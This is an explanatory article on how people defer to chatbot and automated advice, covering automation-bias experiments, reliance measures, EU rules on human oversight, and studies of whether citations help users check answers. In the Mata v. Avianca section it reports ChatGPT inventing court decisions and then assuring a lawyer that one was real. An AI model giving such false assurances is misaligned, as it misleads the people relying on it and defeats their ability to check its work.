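# Who Decides When a Chatbot Advises: Deference to Confident AI Answers and the User's Final Say

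## What it means to have the final say over a chatbot's answer

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary written language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. People ask chatbots for advice about health, study, work and private life, and they are almost always free to reject it. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how much that freedom matters, because people in experiments since the 1990s have followed machine advice that they had the means to recognise as wrong.

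In December 2023, pharmacy researchers at Long Island University reported the results of testing ChatGPT on a set of drug questions. One question was whether a patient could take Paxlovid, an antiviral for COVID-19, with verapamil, a medicine for high blood pressure. ChatGPT answered that the combination would cause no ill effects. In fact, the two drugs can interact and cause large drops in blood pressure, with fainting and dizziness (Deseret News, 2023). In *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients*, a press release from ASHP, an American pharmacists' society, the researcher Sara Grossman warned that a patient unaware of the interaction could suffer a preventable side effect. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times, so the case doesn't show how often today's chatbots get drug interactions wrong.

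A patient at home asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe to take together. The patient has the final say, meaning the right to accept or reject the advice, whether or not they use it. Effective control is the ability to notice when advice is wrong and to act on it. The patient may have no effective control at all, because a fluent sentence declaring the drugs safe together reads the same whether or not it is true. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out that right and wrong chatbot answers can share the same fluency and confidence. They also separate the steps involved, which for this patient are suspecting the answer, checking it against a leaflet or with a pharmacist, finding the error, and letting the finding change the decision. People can fail at any of these steps. Some check and miss the error, and some doubt an answer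 but go along with it anyway.

Deference means accepting an answer because an adviser gave it, instead of using one's own judgement. The term does not imply blame. A patient who accepts what a pharmacist says about verapamil is also deferring, and usually benefits from doing so.

### Trust, reliance and the two ways to go wrong

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 paper on how people choose among AI advisers, distinguishes trust, a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, from reliance, which is whether people act on that party's advice. People can easily rely on a system they distrust, as when a nurse at the end of a shift follows a program because there is no time for anything else. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons besides trust that people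 rely on a system. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' reported trust and intention to rely on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = 0.425, which means the reported attitudes accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. A survey in which people say they distrust chatbots is therefore weak evidence about whether they follow chatbots' advice.

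Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, also gives a stricter definition that comes close to effective control. It requires the person to be able to tell right advice from wrong "and to act upon that discrimination". Someone who blindly copies a perfect adviser meets the looser definition but hasn't shown the ability that the stricter one requires.

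Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 of them right. Anna follows it on 70.

| Anna's decisions | Advice right (80) | Advice wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows (70)** | 60: appropriate reliance | 10: overreliance |
| **Rejects (30)** | 20: underreliance | 10: appropriate reliance |

Anna ends up with 70 correct answers, from the 60 questions where she was right to follow the chatbot and the 10 where she was right to reject its answer. Ben also follows the chatbot on 70 questions, but it is right on all of them. He rejects all 20 of its wrong answers and ends up with 90 correct. Carla follows it on 70 questions too, 50 where it is right and all 20 where it is wrong, and ends up with 50 correct. All three have an overall follow rate of 70 per cent.

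The arithmetic behind this is simple. The number of answers a person follows equals the number of right answers on offer, minus the right ones rejected, plus the wrong ones accepted:

$$\text{followed} = 80 - \text{underreliance} + \text{overreliance}$$

For Anna that is 80 − 20 + 10, for Ben 80 − 10 + 0, and for Carla 80 − 30 + 20. The two kinds of error offset each other, so the overall rate reflects only the difference between them. The follow rate therefore needs to be reported separately for right and wrong advice. Anna's is 75 per cent for right advice and 50 per cent for wrong advice. The overall rate becomes even less informative as the chatbot improves. If a chatbot is right 98 times in 100, a user who rejects only the two wrong answers has a follow rate of 98 per cent, and a user who accepts every answer without checking has a rate of 100 per cent.

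### How experimenters measure deference

Much of the evidence comes from judge-advisor experiments, a design psychologists developed to study advice between people. The participant, as "judge", receives advice and gives the final answer. In the usual two-step version, the participant answers alone, sees the advice, then answers again. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a procedure like this. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applied it to a language model's advice on American law school admission test questions and numerical estimates.

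The follow rate is the share of cases in which the final answer matches the advice. Researchers often call it the agreement fraction. Its weakness, apart from the one in the table, is that it counts people who would have given that answer anyway. The switch rate deals with this by looking only at cases where the person and the machine disagreed at first. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula:

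$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{answers changed to agree with the advice}}{\text{answers that disagreed with it at first}}$$

Two people can both end up agreeing with the advice on 70 questions out of 100 but have different switch rates. If one agreed on 60 from the start and switched to the advice on 10 of the other 40, that person's switch rate is 25 per cent. If the other agreed on only 40 from the start and switched on 30 of the remaining 60, the rate is 50 per cent.

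A switch rate still does not show whether the changes were improvements, so careful studies split it by whether the advice was correct. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for instance, reports separately how often people gave way to correct and to incorrect advice that contradicted them. This does not cover cases where the person and the machine agreed from the beginning. A patient may already believe, wrongly, that the two medicines can be taken together, and the chatbot may confirm it. Raees and Papangelis explain that the older way of scoring counts this as overreliance, while a newer one leaves it out because the advice changed nothing. Neither seems quite right, because the chatbot did not create the mistake but may well have stopped the patient from ringing a pharmacist.

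Switch rates from the laboratory may also understate deference in ordinary use. Participants can abandon a first answer only if they form one before seeing the advice, but people who open a chatbot mostly ask it before forming an answer of their own.

For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance that a person moves from the first estimate towards the adviser's:

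$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who guesses that two cities are 300 kilometres apart, hears 500 and settles on 400 has moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved further towards advisers who seemed better: 48 per cent of the way when the adviser's description suggested high quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and even 32 per cent when it suggested low quality. The weight doesn't measure whether people moved closer to the truth, and an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone compromised or that half copied the advice and half ignored it.

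### Automation bias in the cockpit

Researchers were studying how people follow wrong machine advice before chatbots existed. In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist with a wrong instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters shut it down, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist, according to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*. This is usually called automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including what people observe themselves. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it in 1998 as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished omission errors, where a person misses a problem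 because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, where a person follows a wrong instruction that other available information contradicts.

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to keep a target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced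 events, about 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65 per cent, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

The same students did better overall with the aid, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it. On average, they estimated its reliability at about 82 per cent, below the true figure of 94, so exaggerated trust is a poor explanation for their errors on its own. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no measurable difference, and neither did ordering students to verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify". Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omission errors unchanged.

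Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but professional pilots did much the same. Aviation Today (2000) described simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, those pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

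Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two ways people come to accept a mistaken message. In weak automation bias, they don't look at the other indicators; in strong automation bias, they look but defer to the message anyway. In terms of effective control, a person with the weak form never notices the error, while a person with the strong form sees the contrary evidence but does not act on it. Better evidence on the screen might help with the weak form, but it is harder to see how it would help with the strong one.

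### What a chatbot adds

The cockpit aid had a narrow job, and the students could check it against instruments they knew to be perfect. A chatbot will answer almost any question, and the person asking seldom has a perfect gauge to check it against. Someone who asks about two medicines and then about a tenancy agreement gets the same assured prose both times, even if the model is much better at one subject than the other. Unlike a warning light, a chatbot usually gives reasons, but it often gives no confidence score. Ibrahim and colleagues note that readers take a plain, unhedged statement as a confident one. A score would help only if it were well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matched how often the answer is right. Shaw and Nave coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny.

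These differences also make overreliance harder to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed the existing measures and argue that they assume a single moment of decision, a single recommendation and a known right answer. In a conversation the user asks, objects and rephrases, and after several rounds the chatbot has influenced the question as well as the answer. Its text may be partly wrong, and the user may adopt only some of it. If a user accepts the chatbot's argument for option A but picks B, a follow rate counts that as rejection, which is at best partly true. And when the advice is about leaving a job or a marriage, experimenters have no known right answer to compare it with.

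For open questions of that kind, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that overreliance means relying on the model and not getting the result one wanted. This definition works even when nobody can mark the answers right or wrong, but it would count a user who followed good advice and had bad luck as overreliant. They also suggest measures closer to behaviour, such as comparing a user's text before and after the advice, recording whether the user opens sources, or planting errors in the answers to see who catches them.

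*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports a study of 200 people who planned events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. Participants could request a plan and use as much or as little of it as they liked. The researchers had generated these plans beforehand with GPT-4 and removed one key step from each. They measured reliance by how closely participants' own text resembled the AI's. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the output thoroughly and missed key information. Those who relied on it more also reported more confidence afterwards, both in the AI and in themselves.

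## The view that a person must always have the final say

The case for leaving the final say with a person depends on who answers for a decision, whose life it affects and whether anyone can challenge it, not on whether people are more accurate than machines.

When a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, the patient can demand an explanation, a regulator can withdraw the doctor's licence and a court can award damages. None of this works on a language model, which has no licence or money to lose. Its maker can pay, but the maker never met the patient and may argue that nobody could have predicted the answer. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap". The makers of a machine that learns cannot fully foresee its behaviour, so blaming them seems unfair, and it is hard to find anyone else to blame. If a person has to approve each decision, somebody could always have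 refused it.

People also have a claim to run their own lives, even if they do it badly. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel them. Similarly, under English law, an adult with mental capacity may refuse medical treatment for an irrational reason or for none. A hospital that proved its doctors chose better than its patients would not gain the right to operate without consent, and a chatbot with a perfect record would not gain the right to overrule its users. But this right to refuse does not oblige anyone to think hard before accepting advice, and a patient who tells the doctor to decide is exercising the same right.

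Another argument for giving a person the final say is fairness. Suppose a bank's model correctly predicts whether applicants will repay in 95 cases out of 100, and one of the five errors is a woman refused because of missed payments that were really her former husband's. She can show the error only if the bank tells her why it refused her and someone with the power to change the decision listens. A better model might reduce the five errors to one, but without reasons and a hearing that applicant would still have no remedy. Applicants who were correctly refused may also want the reasons, so that they know what to change before they apply again.

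The claim to run one's own life applies to people taking advice about their own affairs, like the patient asking about verapamil. Answerability and the chance to object matter most when one person decides about another, as a loan officer or a judge does. *Better together*, an article on fairness in European AI law, adds that a human overseer can catch errors and bias, and bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. Whether overseers do catch errors is an empirical question, and the arguments from answerability and self-rule do not depend only on the answer.

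In November 2026 leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to AI once it far surpasses them, a much larger version of the question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, think humanity should in many cases hand over authority. Mills also quoted an earlier remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, explained in Newsweek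 that Amodei opposes AI governing society but distinguishes this from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that he finds having AI complete such tasks clearly desirable in many cases, and he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. Advice does not fit neatly into either of Amodei's categories, because a chatbot that recommends leaving a job neither governs the user nor completes a task for them.

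### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns the idea into product law. It has a category of "high-risk" systems, which includes software for sorting job applications and scoring borrowers, and Article 14 requires companies to design these so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision, the company must supply the system in such a way that the overseer can:

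- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt it with a stop button or something similar.

The powers to override and halt the system give a person the final say. Being able to understand, monitor and interpret the system helps that person tell when something has gone wrong, so Article 14 aims at effective control as well as formal authority. Companies have some leeway, however, because they must enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate".

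Automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act mentions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether making overseers aware of it is enough. A system's design and the conditions in which people use it also cause the bias, and the company that builds the system controls only some of those conditions. A hospital, for example, decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour. In Skitka's second experiment, warning students about both kinds of error reduced only one of them, which gives some support to their doubt.

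Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. A second crew member made no measurable difference in Skitka's simulator. Separate checks may work better than two people watching the same screen, since neither can take a cue from the other, but that experiment gives no evidence of this.

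None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 14 is in the second of these. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards to show companies how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one standard, on quality management,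 had appeared by then.

### Whether an ordinary chatbot falls under it

Article 14 applies to a chatbot only if it is a high-risk system, which depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. The list of uses in Annex III is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It includes an AI system that asks voters for their views and recommends a party, but not a chatbot that neutrally tells them when and where to vote. It also leaves out ordinary advice about medicines, tenancy agreements or marriages, although a chatbot that its maker sells as a medical device could count as high-risk under the rules on products. A company cannot take a system out of the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer, because the Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from being high-risk.

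General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify, because the same product can write a birthday message and rank job applicants. Under the draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The European Commission adds that excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. If that is right, some of the best-known chatbots could fall under Article 14. But the guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

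Even then, the patient at home would gain little. The maker would have to design the chatbot for oversight, but the Act's duties for organisations that use AI do not cover personal, non-professional use, so nobody would have to appoint or train an overseer for a private conversation. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, as FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, reminded its members. But someone who asks ChatGPT about verapamil already knows it is an AI, and knowing this does not help them tell a right answer from a wrong one.

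### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract, if the person explicitly consents or if a law authorises it. If the company relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

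The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, since a clerk could sign a verdict that a computer produced. The Court of Justice ruled on a related problem on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information about her, and she asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weighting secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

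The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a consumer loan to applicants with a poor score. The judges reasoned that without such a rule there would be a gap in the law, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency, which would know, would not have to explain it to the borrower.

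A person's formal power to reject a score does not by itself take the score outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The Court did not say how strongly a lender must draw on the score for the article to apply. The overall rate at which loan officers follow scores cannot settle that question, because it can be high for both careful and careless officers. The ruling also does little for people who take a chatbot's advice about their own lives, because nobody else has made a decision about them that they could contest. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case reported that these were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect.

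### Lawyers who could have checked

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) is the best-known case of professionals who had full authority over a chatbot's output but did not exercise it. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it supplied court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered that it was. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading the decisions. When Avianca's lawyers said they could not find the decisions, Schwartz and LoDuca stood by the brief and gave the court what they presented as the text of the decisions.

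Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'", he wrote (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers have a duty to make sure their filings are accurate. Either lawyer could have stopped the brief by looking for the cases in a legal database. Schwartz had enough doubt to ask a question, but he asked the same chatbot that had made up the cases. In Jovchevski and colleagues' terms, this is closer to weak automation bias than to strong, since neither lawyer looked at independent evidence before filing.

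Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, mostly false citations. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Hicks points out that most involve people representing themselves, so the total can't be read as a count of careless lawyers. The database includes a few cases of alleged but unconfirmed AI use, and it omits invented citations that no court noticed. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings drew on AI and were accurate.

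Senior lawyers can make this mistake too. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting The Guardian, describes a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an invented precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may have relied on an AI answer without opening a chatbot.

### Green's objection and the moral crumple zone

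Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that assign people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes from experiments on human review that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make faulty systems easier to adopt. An agency that wants a questionable algorithm can point to the official who is free to overrule it, which makes it harder for critics to object.

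In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, although its developer kept the method secret. The court barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence and required that they receive written warnings about its limits. It thus relied on judges to discount a score whose workings they could not inspect. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute in Germany, complains in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

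The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish challenges the argument from answerability. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the command to close the valve, whether or not it had closed. Operators took this to mean that the valve was shut, yet they received much of the blame for the accident.

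A rule that a person must always approve the decision ensures that there is someone to blame for a mistake, even if that person could not have prevented it. Schwartz and LoDuca could have found their mistake with a short search, so holding them responsible seems fair. It is much less clear what to expect of a caseworker who has three minutes for each file and no access to the data behind a score. The same question arises when chatbot companies ask users to check important answers, as they commonly do. For the patient with two medicines, such a notice is reasonable if the patient has a leaflet available and can follow it. Otherwise it mostly moves responsibility from the company to the patient.

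### Requiring proof that oversight works

Green proposes that a government agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead. Much of the burden now falls on the official using the algorithm. The proposal would shift it to the institution, which can choose a different system or give staff more time. Green does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

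An agency could test its overseers with planted errors, much as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest for chatbots. Suppose it slips 200 wrong recommendations into a year's files and staff reverse 20 of them. Staff had the right to overrule all 200 but stopped only a tenth. The agency would also have to count how often staff reversed correct recommendations, since reviewers who reject everything would catch all 200. Such a test costs money and needs cases with a known right answer, which are easier to find in benefit claims than in child protection. Staff who know about the test may also be more careful than usual. Laux and Ruschemeier propose a more modest step, that the technical standards under the AI Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

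Defenders of Article 14 can also argue that Green's evidence supports their kind of law. If people fail because systems are opaque and badly designed, it makes sense to require makers to design better ones, and Article 14 does so. That is a fair answer to the charge that the law merely places a person next to a machine. It is a weaker answer to the problem of automation bias, because the Act requires awareness of the bias but sets no level of performance that overseers must reach.

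A further reply is that the answerable person need not review every output. Article 22 lets people contest a decision after it is made, and the person affected has a strong motive to find the mistake. The woman whom the bank refused knows which debts were her husband's, and she will look harder at her own file than an official reading the fortieth file of the day. This satisfies much of the argument from fairness without assuming that overseers are constantly alert. It works only if people learn that a decision has gone against them, have the means to object and can still undo the damage. The patient whom a chatbot advises to take verapamil with Paxlovid has no such appeal and has to catch the mistake before swallowing the tablets.

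## The view that showing sources keeps users in control

Source transparency means showing users the documents behind an answer in a form they can open and read. Its supporters argue that this gives people effective control as well as the final say. The patient asking about Paxlovid and verapamil cannot see how a language model arrived at its answer, and without a source can only trust the answer or ignore it. A link to the leaflet lets the patient check it.

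A chatbot's own reasons are a poor substitute for a source. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a model's developers struggle to establish whether its stated reasons match the process that produced the answer. Someone other than the model wrote the leaflet, so a user can check the answer against it without relying on the model.

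*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight Americans who use AI. The interviewees valued sources as evidence they could judge for themselves, but complained about the effort of checking them. In the same researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, adding sources or confidence ratings had only small effects on how people perceived an answer, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

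### How a chatbot produces a cited answer

When a chatbot answers from its training alone, it does not consult any document. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until it predicts text well, but keeps no record of which page a sentence came from. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) calls this a "source barrier", which leaves users unable to easily check the answer or estimate how far to trust it. If the user asks for a source, the model can generate one as it does any other answer, by producing likely text. Steven Schwartz got his non-existent court decisions from ChatGPT this way.

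A chatbot that cites real documents usually works in four steps:

1. **Search.** The system turns the user's question into a query and sends it to a search engine or a private collection of documents.
2. **Selection.** It ranks the passages it finds and keeps a few. Some systems rank them by the words they share with the query. Others convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that "high blood pressure" can match "hypertension".
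3. **Drafting.** The model receives the chosen passages together with the question and writes an answer.
4. **Attaching links.** The system places links to the passages beside the sentences they are supposed to support.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In the leading services, the model itself often controls what it searches for and where it puts citations, according to *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026).

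Some systems repeat the search. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built one for skin doctors called CORA. It searches clinical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, checks whether the passages are sufficient and, if not, rewrites the query to fill the gaps and searches again. On 4,855 multiple-choice questions, CORA found evidence it rated sufficient within three rounds only 45.5 per cent of the time. On those questions it raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, the weakest of five models, from 76.9 to 85.5 per cent, and that of GPT-5 from 92.7 to 93.0 per cent.

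Searching therefore gives the model better material, which can improve the answer even if nobody opens a link, and it gives the user something to check. Only the second effect bears on the user's control. Checking matters because the four steps don't guarantee that the draft matches the passages. The model can misread a passage, merge two passages into a claim that neither supports, or write from its training and attach the closest matching link.

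### What opening a source can settle

If the chatbot links its statement about Paxlovid and verapamil to a page on a hospital's website, the patient can open the link and check whether the page exists, who published it and whether it contains the statement. The decisions Schwartz cited would have failed the first check. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), an evaluation of AI research tools, similarly tests whether a link works, whether the page is relevant and whether the facts match.

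A page can pass all of these tests and still be out of date, or written for patients with different conditions. For this reason, *Verified Misguidance* (2026) scores whether a source is suitable separately from whether the answer is faithful to it. The patient can see that a hospital published the page, but may not know enough to tell whether its advice applies to them.

### When checking is easier than doing the work

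Sources give control only to people who use them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is partly a choice about how much effort to spend. A person with an AI's answer can accept it, check it or do the task alone, and accepting it takes almost no work. On this theory, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided.

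Vasconcelos and colleagues give no formula for the choice between accepting and checking, but a simple version would be that checking pays when

$$p \times L > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is the loss from following a wrong answer and *c* is the cost of a check that would catch the error. If one answer in ten is wrong and each mistake costs an hour, checking saves six minutes on average, so a two-minute check is worthwhile. If the chatbot improves until one answer in a hundred is wrong, checking saves 36 seconds on average and the same check no longer pays. Better chatbots therefore give people less reason to open sources. A dangerous drug interaction is different, because the loss is so large that checking makes sense even when errors are rare.

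Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the AI's choice of exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighted route had no measurable effect on overreliance, as the theory predicts, because people could easily solve those mazes themselves. The researchers expected it to help in 25-by-25 mazes but found no clear effect there either. It did reduce overreliance in 50-by-50 mazes. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people overrelied more than with the highlighted route and about as much as with no explanation. Raising the payment for each correct answer from one cent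 to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

In a small exploratory comparison, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This encourages supporters of sources because it suggests that people rarely follow advice when they can see that it is wrong. But mazes are unusually easy to check. Everyone knows that a path can't go through a wall, and every wrong route did. To catch a wrong statement about verapamil, the patient has to open the page, find the relevant passage and understand it. Checking a long web page probably takes an effort closer to that of checking the written directions than the blue line.

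Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They collected 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation made verification possible, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. There was no such gain in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three the gain also occurred without the explanations. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, so the pattern depends partly on their judgement.

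Whether highlighted text helps depends on the question. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm it. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights some words of praise, the reader still has to finish the review, because it may turn negative later.

Some evidence can refute an answer but not confirm it. A route through a wall proves that the route is wrong, but it doesn't prove that the maze has no way out. A leaflet that lists verapamil as dangerous with Paxlovid refutes the chatbot's answer, but a page that doesn't mention verapamil doesn't confirm it, because the page's list may be incomplete. Comparisons need more evidence. Fok and Weld predict that the path to one exit will not help people decide which of three exits is nearest, but that the paths to all three will. Likewise, a source in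 favour of one treatment doesn't show which of three treatments is best, and no document can settle whether someone should leave a marriage.

### What links changed in practice

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of sources by giving 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In a pilot, fewer than half of the people had answered each question correctly. For each question, participants saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI that the researchers described as similar to ChatGPT. The answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. Each participant saw all four combinations twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere.

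| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

With no explanation or links, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of questions, for which the wrong answer tended to sound more plausible. Adding links cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by about six. This is evidence that sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which the stricter definition of appropriate reliance requires. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

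With links and no explanation, people still followed about two thirds of the wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, people's average confidence in their final answer was also higher with links (5.43 out of 7) than without them (4.92), although most of those answers were wrong.

Kim and colleagues found that the linked sources were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate, but most participants never opened any. When people opened a source for a wrong answer, they ended up correct only 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent when they left the links closed. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not account for all of that difference.

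Checking sources can work well when the error is specific. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people answered questions with the real ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first, then looked at the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it.

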